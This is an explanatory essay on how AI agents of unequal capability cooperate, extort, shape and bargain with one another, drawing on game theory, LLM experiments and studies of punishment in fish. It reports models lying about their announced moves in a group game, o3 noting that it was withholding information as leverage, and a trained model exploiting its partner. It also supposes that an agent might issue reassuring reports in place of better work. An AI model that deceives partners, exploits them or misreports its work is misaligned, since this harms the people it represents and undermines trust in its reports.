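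Even a weak AI agent can run ordinary computer programs, which are far more powerful than finite automata. Fortnow and Whang prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, some programs that run in a reasonable time have a best response that no program can find or even come close to. Learning the best response is easier if the weaker player has limited memory. Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* gives an algorithm that provably gets close to the best response against such opponents, even if they adapt.

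### When a longer memory is a handicap

Gilboa and Samet's stronger player reasons perfectly, but players that find their strategies by trial and error may not benefit from having more strategies to choose from. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) simulated an endlessly repeated donation game. Some players remembered both players' last moves, some only their partner's last move, and some nothing. Each player started with a random strategy. From time to time it tried another random strategy that its memory allowed, and it usually switched if the new one earned more.

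The table gives average payoffs per round when help is worth 1 to the recipient.

| Pair | Helping costs 0.2 | Helping costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both remember both moves | 0.478 each | 0.135 each |
| One remembers both moves, the other only its partner's | 0.377 and 0.402 | 0.091 and 0.142 |
| Both remember only the partner's move | 0.382 each | 0.114 each |

In the mixed pairs, the player with the shorter memory earned more at all nine costs of helping, from 0.1 to 0.9. Schmid and colleagues explain that a player with fewer strategies to search discovers more quickly that it earns more by refusing to help. When helping costs 0.5, the choice of memory is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player earns more with the shorter memory whatever the other has, but both would earn more if both had the longer one. When helping costs 0.2, a player earns more with the longer memory if its partner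 also has it.

The result depends on how the players learn. Players with longer memories did dominate when helping reduced the helper's payoff only slightly and players almost never switched to a worse strategy. Schmid and colleagues also cite experiments in which people did worse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they had to memorise something else at the same time. A language model doesn't choose its strategies at random, so the simulations show that more memory can be a disadvantage but don't establish that it usually will be.

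### Simple rules that a cleverer partner can't beat

A player with a short memory can also choose a rule that a more sophisticated partner cannot exploit. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied rules that respond only to the other player's last *n* moves. They call such a rule a partner strategy if it is never the first to refuse help and no opponent, however long its memory, can earn more against it than by always helping.

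For rules that only count refusals, the condition is that each refusal in memory lowers the chance of helping by at least *c*/(*nb*). With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and a memory of three rounds (*n* = 3), that is 1/9. The player always helps if it remembers no refusals, and helps with a probability of at most 8/9 after one, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. An opponent that refuses saves 1, but the refusal stays in memory for three rounds and lowers the opponent's chance of receiving 3 by at least 1/9 in each, so the opponent loses at least 1 in total.

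A longer memory doesn't help the opponent because the rule depends only on the opponent's last *n* moves. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that the opponent always has a best response that uses only those moves.

These rules remove the opponent's incentive to refuse, but they don't always protect the player that uses them. Suppose a player remembers one round and forgives a refusal two thirds of the time, the most the condition allows. An opponent that always refuses earns 3 points, the same as it would earn by helping, while the forgiving player earns only a third of a point. If the player forgives only one refusal in three, an opponent that always refuses earns 2 points, so it has a clear reason to help.

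The player must also notice when its partner refuses. If a tit-for-tat player detects only a fraction *d* of refusals, its partner gains 1 point from each refusal and loses 3*d* points on average. Cooperation can then last if *d* is at least one third, so the weaker player can miss up to two thirds of refusals without giving its partner a reason to refuse more often. But an agent that can't tell a careful code review from a careless one may detect almost none, and no rule based on past moves can make up for that.

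### Extortion, and when to refuse it

Simple rules can also exploit other players. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who looks back only one round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) explains. An extortionate strategy uses this to keep its gain, measured from the payoff for mutual refusal, at a fixed multiple of its partner's gain.

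Suppose an extortioner wants its gain over mutual refusal to be three times its partner's. With the payoffs above, it can do this by helping with probability 0.6 after its partner helps and never after its partner refuses. If the partner always helps, it earns 1.8 per round and the extortioner earns 3.4, for gains of 0.8 and 2.4. If the partner helps only half the time, the gains fall to 0.4 and 1.2. The partner can't change the ratio, and it earns most by always helping.

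In the unequal donation game, the strong player S withheld help because its partner had little to offer. An extortioner's partner has as much to offer as the extortioner, but is exploited because it adapts to a fixed rule. Following that rule takes almost no skill, so a weak agent could extort a strong one just as easily.

If the extortioner will never change its rule, a partner that cares only about its own payoff should give in, since it gets 1.8 per round by giving in and 1 by refusing. If the extortioner can change, refusing may be better. The extortioner loses 2.4 in each round of refusal, while its partner loses only 0.8. Suppose the extortioner would switch to full mutual help after *k* rounds of refusal. Measured against the refusal payoff of 1, the partner then gains nothing for *k* rounds and 2 per round afterwards, instead of 0.8 in every round. Refusing is better if δ*ᵏ* > 0.4,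 where δ is the chance of another round. If δ is 0.9, the partner should hold out if it expects the extortioner to yield within eight rounds.

*Outlearning extortioners* (2023) finds that unbending players can bring about fairness and cooperation. Extortioners are harder to discipline if they receive a bonus for outdoing others, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019). An AI agent could face a similar incentive if its developer rewards it for beating rivals instead of for its own total score.

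People often give in to extortion by a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), volunteers played against computer programs. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. The volunteers may have seen no point in punishing a program to change its behavior.

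### Training a model to shape its partner

An extortioner profits from the way its partner adapts, without trying to change it. A more ambitious player can try to influence what its partner learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained language models to do this in several games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, so they started with the same capability but were trained differently.

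The players played trials of five episodes, each 20 rounds long. One player, an ordinary learner, saw only the moves from the last round. After each episode it adjusted its parameters to earn more, treating its partner as a fixed part of the environment. The other player, the shaper, also saw running totals of the outcomes. It adjusted its parameters only after all five episodes, to raise its total earnings across them. This gave it a reason to accept a loss in one episode if that made the learner more helpful in the next.

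Two ordinary learners ended up refusing to help each other and earned 1 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 per round, out of a maximum of 4, and the learner earned 0.10. In tests with learners that were more or less inclined to help at the start, shapers averaged 3.97.

This is worse for the victim than extortion. An extortioner can't earn more than about 3.67 from a partner that knows its own interests, because beyond that point the partner would do better by always refusing. The learner could have secured 1 per round by refusing, but its training led it to keep helping for almost nothing in return. During training, the shaper first helped much less often, then held steady at a level that kept the learner helping, and finally withdrew most of its remaining help.

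Extra information did not explain the shaper's advantage. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner running totals for the current episode, both players still earned 1. Shaping can also support cooperation if the shaper's payoffs favor it. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual help from 3 to 6, mutual help emerged in every run, and the learner earned 2.86.

The experiment used only one small model and allowed only two moves, with no conversation. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models are better at shaping and whether smaller ones are easier to shape.

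### Mixed groups of models

The closest evidence on agents of unequal skill comes from groups that combine models from different developers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five, for ten rounds at a time. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it had announced.

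The largest differences appeared in the Diner's Dilemma, where five agents each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each agent earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any single agent earns more by ordering the expensive meal. The table gives average payoffs when the lone agent announced first.

| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
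|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap meal in roughly a third of rounds with GPT and half of rounds with Claude, while the others nearly always ordered the expensive one. Each cheap order lowered Llama's payoff by 3.8 and raised each of the others' by 1.2. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama tended to treat announcements as commitments, whereas GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. Llama did worse when it heard more announcements, and its payoff fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude when it announced last.

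Llama is the oldest and weakest of the three models, but the result is poor evidence that stronger models outwit weaker ones. The gap was there in the first round, before any agent could have studied the others. Five Llama agents playing together earned 2.99 each, while five GPT agents earned only 2.00. Llama's readiness to order cheaply therefore helped it among other Llama agents but hurt it among agents that did not reciprocate. It did not reliably stop ordering cheaply when the others took advantage.

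In the other five games the differences were much smaller, at most 0.45 in a public goods game and less than 0.40 in three others. Shi and colleagues suggest that one-sided cooperators lose most where cooperation transfers payoffs directly to those who don't cooperate, as when diners split a bill. An agent that trusts the others loses less in games where everyone gains from coordinating or from choosing differently.

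Claude and GPT became honest with each other but did not cooperate. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive meal, and the trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2.00. An agent that rates its partners by whether they do what they say they will do may therefore trust one that never helps it.

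### Whether capability itself lowers cooperation

Stronger agents might exploit weaker ones more by being less willing to help anyone than by being more skilled. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 in a setting where ten agents each held information that the others needed for their tasks. Sending information did not affect the sender's own revenue, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total.

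Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Yadav and colleagues measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They found no significant correlation between these ratings and performance (*r* = 0.16, *p* = 0.71). With only eight models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

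Low scores can also reflect poor execution rather than a refusal to help. Yadav and colleagues separated the two by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests and agents mainly had to decide whether to send information, o3 reached 15% of perfect play and o3-mini 17%. When the system answered every request, both exceeded 90%. The two models were about equally reluctant to share, so the large difference in the original test is not good evidence that the stronger one was less cooperative.

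o3 seems to have treated the task as a negotiation. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the notes described waiting for replies before sending anything, a crude form of reciprocity that reduced the total here because no agent needed a reason to help. When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks.

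All ten agents in each group ran on the same model, so the experiment compares groups of different capability but does not show how o3 would treat a weaker partner or how that partner would respond.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

A deployed model's strategy is only partly fixed. Its parameters usually stay the same until its developer updates them, but its behaviour also depends on its instructions, its notes and what its partner tells it. A more persuasive agent may be able to talk it out of a rule that a finite automaton would follow forever. A user can prevent this by letting a short program decide when the agent helps. The owner of a stronger agent can do the same, so a fixed rule doesn't favour either side by itself. If both agents follow the extortionate rule described above, they soon stop helping each other and each earns 1.

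The unlimited player in Gilboa and Samet's game has to learn about the machine while playing it, but AI agents can often learn about their opponents beforehand. A stronger agent's owner can download an open-weight model and play thousands of practice games against copies of it, without provoking a lasting punishment from the real agent. The weaker agent's private instructions may still hide something as hard to discover as the combination lock, unless the stronger agent can inspect its code. Developers of unreleased models have a further advantage, because outsiders can't practise against their models. But practice helps only if the weaker agent's strategy has a flaw. An agent with a sound partner strategy benefits when others know it, because they have less reason to test whether it will tolerate a refusal.

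Many agents adapt through notes and conversation text without changing their parameters. The shaping experiment tested only agents whose parameters changed between episodes, so it applies most directly to models that developers retrain on records of their own interactions. A weak agent that follows tit-for-tat loses at most one round to a partner that never cooperates. But if its developer keeps retraining it to earn more from a stronger partner, it may learn to accept terms that are worse than no cooperation.

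## What happens when stronger and weaker agents bargain

In the unequal donation game, cooperation can last on many different terms, so a better bargainer can gain more without ending it. When the weaker player's help is worth 0.5 to the stronger one, the weaker player gains 0.11 per round on the worst terms it will accept, and the stronger player gains 0.28. On the best terms the stronger player will offer, the weaker player gains 1.25 per round and the stronger player gains 0.05.

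A reciprocal agent also has to know how much help it receives. If its partner promises 45% of the help it could give and delivers 30%, the agent can respond only if it notices the shortfall.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence on both points from a market with real goods. The week-long experiment involved 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

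Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, which scores 7 points below Opus on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Agents in the real market, one of the two all-Opus ones, struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. They didn't learn which market was real, or that the models had differed, until after a survey.

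In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Comparing sales of the same item across markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sellers received $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. These estimates may overstate how much better Opus haggled, because Opus agents may also have found better opportunities.

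Instructions mattered less than the model. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard and others to be nice, but hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who requested it. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

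People with the weaker agent seemed not to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

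With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Still, the participants had an advantage over ordinary traders because Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets before asking them to rank the markets.

The human owners gave the ratings, so the survey doesn't show whether the agents could tell they were getting poor terms. The market also offered little chance to retaliate, because it lasted a week and nobody had to decide whether to keep trading with a partner who had overcharged them. Project Deal is therefore evidence that gains were divided unequally and that people were poor at detecting it, but it did not test whether either of these breaks up a repeated relationship.

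### How capability affects the division

In most simulations with more models and more trades, stronger agents get better terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. Among six versions of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

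The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable, which is a lot of money on a home.

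A price alone doesn't show how two agents divide the gains from a trade. Suppose a seller will accept as little as $60 and a buyer will pay up to $100. Any price in between benefits both, and the $40 difference is the surplus. A price of $80 splits the surplus equally. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard theoretical benchmark, gives the same split if neither side gets anything without a deal.

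Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues measured these shares in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), using a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. Every model bought from and sold to every other model and a copy of itself, and neither side knew the other's limit. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus when the two sides reached a deal.

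| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 exploited this most, opening at three times its cost while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. It took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% against a copy of itself.

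Although o3 bargained hard, it had the highest rate of agreement in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals and got the smallest share. These agents had expert bargaining advice in their prompts, which may help explain why o3 did so well. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, o3 also got good prices but closed fewer deals than average.

Agents can learn to bargain without becoming more capable in general. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on example negotiations, the models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, although they closed fewer deals.

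### Whether inequality shrinks the total

A weak bargainer could hurt both sides by agreeing to a wasteful contract or failing to reach one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested this in a simulated supply chain. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When each of nine models from three companies bargained with a copy of itself, the pairs lost an average of 4.56% of the possible surplus. The loss was 1.11% for the companies' flagship models, 3.59% for the middle tier and 8.98% for the weakest.

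Those pairs were equally capable. Liang and Xu then matched OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, earned $931 as a seller and $824 as a buyer, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 and $562. Their combined profit was about $1,500 whichever model sold, and mismatched pairs realised as much of the possible surplus as matched ones, so inequality changed how the money was split without reducing the total. GPT-5.2 seems to have gained partly by holding out, since its sales took 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini's.

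This comparison covers only neighbouring tiers. Liang and Xu did not pair a flagship with one of the weakest models, whose own negotiations wasted much more. A wider capability gap could therefore still reduce the total.

Capability poorly predicted how models from different companies divided the surplus. When selling to rival companies' flagship models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Both models had wasted less than 2% of the surplus when bargaining with copies of themselves, so Qwen3-Max was good at finding efficient contracts but not at claiming a share.

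The penalty for delay mattered even more. The prompts specified how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's average share was about 67% when delay hurt the seller more and 26% when it hurt the buyer more. Swapping the models' roles changed this share by only about 17 points. A weaker agent may therefore get better terms than a stronger one if it loses less from delay.

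*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but its experiment can't show whether a better model would beat a worse one. Four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house, each only against a copy of itself, so a low price was a bad result for one copy and a good result for the other. The experiment does show that these models responded poorly to their own bargaining position. Sellers with weak alternatives and little time still opened near the highest price the buyer could pay.

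Careful prompting may also matter more than the results from Project Deal's brief instructions suggest. *Advancing AI Negotiations*, by Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), describes a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often.

### Whether larger models are more persuasive

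Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found that larger models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones. They gave seven open-weight models short texts to classify, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. If stronger agents got better terms by persuading their partners, larger models should be more persuasive in general.

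Models often changed their answers, but size did not reliably predict which ones did. Small Gemma and Llama models swayed their larger relatives about as much as, or more than, the larger models swayed them. Small Qwen models were less effective against large ones. The listener mattered more than the speaker, since models differed about twice as much in how easily they changed their answers as in how well they persuaded others. Confident models could still be easy to sway. The largest Gemma model was the easiest of all, even though its answers were almost perfectly consistent when it worked alone.

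Qwen 72B was influenced less by Llama 70B when it could see its own first answer. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete reversal), the influence was 0.13 when Qwen could see that answer and 0.76 when it couldn't. Seeing its own first answer made no difference to Llama. An agent might therefore benefit from writing down its limit before a negotiation starts, but this would have to be tested for each model.

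Persuasion between newer models also varies from pair to pair. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had a large persuasive effect on the smaller Gemma 4 31B, while Grok 4.20 had none.

These results are compatible with the bargaining experiments. The classification task involved a single exchange with no stakes, whereas a negotiator also chooses its opening offer, how much to concede and when to walk away. Liang and Xu repeated their negotiations using only numerical offers, and the differences between companies' models persisted. Much of a bargaining advantage may therefore come from the offers rather than the arguments for them.

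### Which bad terms an agent can detect

An agent can recognise a deal that is worse than no deal from its own information alone, as when a seller compares the price with its costs. Yet weak models sometimes accept such deals. In a third of the negotiations in the Yale-led tournament, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal would hurt at least one side. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell below its minimum 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time, while o3 never did so when selling to a copy of itself.

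In the supply-chain experiment, one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of deals between the weakest models, 0.6% of deals between mid-tier models and none between flagship models. The losing agents often calculated that they had made a profit. One buyer offered $2,400 for goods with an expected revenue of about $2,161 and calculated that this left it a small profit. Most of these errors came from two older models that don't reason at length before answering, while GPT-5-mini made none when bargaining with itself. A short program that checks the arithmetic could catch these errors.

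It is much harder to detect a deal that is better than no deal but worse than one the partner would have accepted. The person whose agent sold the bike for $38 could not have known from that sale alone that the same buyer would pay $65. An agent may not know what an item is worth to its own user. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, agents ranked 61% of book pairs in the same order as their users did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

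Repeated trades provide more evidence, but slowly. As an illustration, suppose a buyer can estimate the fair price of each item only with a typical error (standard deviation) of $10, and a stronger partner overcharges it by $2.50 every time. The buyer needs about 64 trades before the average overcharge is twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. If σ is the typical error and *x* the overcharge, the number of trades is

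(2σ/*x*)².

Halving the overcharge from $2.50 to $1.25 raises the number of trades before the buyer reaches the threshold from 64 to 256. The partner then collects $320 in that time instead of $160. If the relationship is likely to last, a stronger agent can therefore gain more in total by overcharging less on each trade. Better estimates protect the buyer far more than patience does. With a typical error of $2.50, the buyer would detect the original overcharge after about four trades.

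### Missed defections and false alarms

An agent defects when it fails to deliver what it agreed to, for example by only pretending to do a code review it promised. Hard bargaining is not in itself a defection, because an agent that openly demands a lot in return leaves its partner free to refuse. If the partner accepts, the two can reciprocate on those terms.

A partner that misses a defection can't answer it, and one that sees a defection where there was none punishes honest help. A tit-for-tat player that raises no false alarms can miss up to two thirds of defections when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. False alarms leave it less room for error. If it detects a share *d* of defections and mistakes a share *f* of honest help for defection, a partner's defection raises the chance that it refuses in the next round only from *f* to *d*. In a relationship that is very likely to continue, the partner then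 has a reason to keep helping only if

*d* − *f* ≥ *c*/*b*.

False alarms weaken the partner's incentive to help because they punish it even when it helps. An agent that catches 60% of defections but also mistakes 40% of honest help for defection deters its partner less than one that catches 35% and never raises a false alarm.

Suppose helping costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, and a weak agent catches 30% of a stronger partner's defections and raises false alarms 5% of the time. If the partner always helps, it gains 1.85 per round. If it always defects, the weak agent still helps in 70% of rounds, so the partner gains 2.1 per round and the weak agent loses 0.7. The partner therefore has no reason to reciprocate, even though the weak agent is following a reciprocal rule. The weak agent could still discover that it was doing worse than it would alone by keeping a running total of what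 it gives and gets, even if it couldn't identify which rounds its partner cheated in. That check fails if the agent can't measure the value of the help it receives.

False alarms can destroy cooperation even when both agents want it. If two tit-for-tat players never miss a defection but each mistakes help for defection 1% of the time, one of them will wrongly retaliate after about 50 rounds on average. The other then retaliates, and they take turns refusing to help, which halves their gains from 2 to 1 per round. About 100 rounds later, another false alarm makes both refuse at once, and neither ever helps again. Agents that traded favours every minute would typically reach this point in two and a half hours.

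Forgiveness can repair such breaks, but an agent that detects defections poorly can't forgive many of them. If it ignores a fraction *g* of apparent defections, the condition becomes (1 − *g*)(*d* − *f*) ≥ *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 again, an agent that detects 90% of defections with a false-alarm rate of 1% can forgive up to 63% of apparent defections. An agent that detects 60% with a false-alarm rate of 10% can forgive only a third.

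A stronger agent may catch more real defections and still raise many false alarms, because a weaker partner's honest mistakes can look like defections. If one in five of the weaker agent's bug fixes fails despite its best efforts, its results alone may look the same as those of an agent that skips one fix in five. If the stronger agent retaliates after every failure, it will withhold help from a partner that was cooperating. The weaker agent, which had no reason to expect this, may mistake it for a defection and retaliate in turn.

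## Punishment when one side can hit harder

In most of the examples so far, agents have retaliated by withholding help. An agent can also punish a partner actively, by giving something up to make the partner worse off. Such punishment can discourage cheating when the two are equals. But when one side can do far more damage, it may be able to get help without giving any.

### When punishment pays

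*Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) uses a definition from the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker. An animal that has been cheated accepts a temporary loss in order to harm the cheat, and the cheat then cooperates more, which makes up for the loss. Punishment in this sense benefits the victim only if the later cooperation is worth more than the combined losses from punishing and from any retaliation.

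Let *p* be the cost of punishing, *b* the value of one round of the partner's help, and *m* the average number of extra rounds of help that the punishment brings. If the partner hits back with probability ρ, and its blow costs the punisher *h*, punishing pays when

*m*·*b* > *p* + ρ·*h*.

The partner must also have a reason to give in. If it expects punishment after every refusal, each punishment must reduce its payoff by more than *c*, the amount it saves by refusing.

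Suppose two equally capable systems have *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and either can give up 1 to make the other lose 2. Punishing each refusal once is then enough to deter both. If the punished system retaliates once, the punisher loses 3 in total, which two extra rounds of help more than make up for.

Now suppose a strong player, S, and a weak player, W, can punish each other. W loses 5 each time S punishes it, while S loses only 0.5 each time W punishes it. Whichever player punishes still loses 1 by doing so.

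| | S punishes W | W punishes S |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the punisher | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the target | 5 | 0.5 |
| Target's saving from one refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Target does better by | helping | refusing |
| Punisher's total loss if the target hits back once | 1.5 | 6 |

S can deter W by punishing slightly more than one in five refusals, but W can't deter S even by punishing every refusal. Even if punishing S did win W one extra round of help, it would benefit W only if the chance of retaliation were below 40%.

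W can punish S better by refusing to help, which deprives S of 3 per round and saves W 1. But if S gives no help and punishes every refusal, W loses 1 per round by helping and 5 by refusing, so W helps. S then gains 3 per round, compared with 2 from mutual help. This coercion works only if W can't leave, since W would lose nothing by leaving. S must also be willing to carry out its threat. If W never gave in, S would lose 1 each time it punished W and would do better to stop, although W would lose 5 each time until then.

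### Why punishment flows downwards

Clutton-Brock and Parker argued that punishment works best when directed down a dominance hierarchy, a stable ranking in which lower members defer to higher ones. A dominant animal can punish a subordinate with little fear of retaliation, while a subordinate that punishes a dominant one risks being harmed in return. The subordinate therefore has a reason to cooperate that the dominant animal lacks.

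Dominant animals may have other reasons to punish. According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, most animals that punish are dominant members of their group, who control its resources and benefit most from others' cooperation. *Both Loved and Feared* adds that the same act of punishment uses up a smaller share of a dominant individual's resources.

Clear cases of punishment in animals are rare. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* found that females did not punish partners that had been absent from nursing. It suggests that punishment may evolve more easily where there is a pronounced hierarchy.

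### Male and female cleaner fish

Some of the best evidence that dominant animals punish subordinates comes from the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish. It eats parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefers their protective mucus, and clients often leave when it bites them to get it. When a male and a female clean the same client, only the one that bites gets the mucus, but both lose the client if it leaves. The male, which is larger, often chases the female after she bites.

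In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010) tested whether males benefit from this chasing. They trained eight pairs to feed from acrylic plates that held fish flakes and prawn. The fish preferred prawn, but the researchers removed the plate as soon as either fish ate any. After a chase, females were less likely to eat prawn from a second plate 60 seconds later, and males got more food. When a partition prevented chasing, females that had eaten prawn once were just as likely to eat it again, and males did not get more food.

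Reciprocity predicts that an animal will cooperate more with a familiar partner, because the two are more likely to meet again. Female cleaner fish did the opposite in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2012), which paired 24 females with their usual male partner and with a male stranger of about the same size. The females cooperated more with the strangers, eating more flakes per piece of prawn, and the strangers also chased them more. When a partition prevented chasing, the females cooperated less with both kinds of male. Familiarity had no significant effect on how the males fed, and females do not punish males for cheating.

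A small size difference was enough to produce this one-sided arrangement. The males averaged 8.2 cm in length and the females 7.0 cm. In one new pair the difference was only 0.5 cm, and the female immediately became dominant, so the researchers excluded that pair from their analysis.

Raihani and colleagues found that more intense chasing made females less likely to cheat one minute later, but had no significant effect after 30 to 60 minutes. Punishment can still be worthwhile because cleaners interact with clients about 2,300 times a day, so the male benefits almost at once. A stronger AI agent that deals with a weaker one every few seconds could also quickly make up for the effort of a threat.

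Females also cheat sooner when the male can't see them. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021) tested 12 pairs in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, placing the male behind either a clear or an opaque partition while the female fed. She ate an average of 4.5 flake items before taking prawn when he was visible, and 3.6 when he was not. The difference was larger for females with more punitive partners. But males punished early cheating whether or not they had been able to see it. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that the males may have responded to some change in the females' behaviour after cheating.

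These patterns could help distinguish reciprocity from cooperation under threat in the records of two AI agents. A weaker agent is probably not helping in the hope of future favours if it helps most when its partner is threatening it and less when the partner can't observe it.

### Cichlids that pay to stay

In *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, punishment accompanies a real exchange. A breeding pair lets smaller fish live in its territory, and these helpers defend it and dig sand out of the shelter. Helpers can't survive without the protection of the shelter and the group. Under the pay-to-stay hypothesis, they work in return for being allowed to stay, so the breeders should punish them if they stop working.

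Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, kept helpers in their group but prevented them from working. They tested 24 groups, each with one helper and two breeders. Every group went through four 12-minute treatments, in which partitions stopped the helper from digging, from attacking an egg predator, from both, or from neither. After each treatment, the researchers removed the partitions and watched for another 12 minutes.

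After helpers had been unable to dig, the breeders were about 50% more aggressive towards them for the first six minutes. Over the full 12 minutes the increase was about 30%, slightly short of statistical significance. The helpers made 50% more submissive displays but did not dig more. Naef and Taborsky repeated the procedure in half of the groups, with no predator and no sand in the shelter. The partitions then had no effect on aggression, so confinement alone doesn't explain the result.

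Breeders did not punish helpers for failing to defend the territory, perhaps because there were no eggs or young to protect. The helpers still increased their defence by about 50% once they could see the predator again. They may have been trying to prevent punishment or had their own reasons to attack.

The experiment shows that breeders respond to missing work, but not that punishment restores it. Instead of digging, the helpers appeased the breeders, possibly because the breeders wouldn't let them into the shelter to dig. The breeders also punished helpers that had no way of doing the work. A stronger AI agent that judges a weaker one only by its results could likewise punish it for failing at something it couldn't do, and the weaker agent might respond with apologies or reassuring reports rather than better work.

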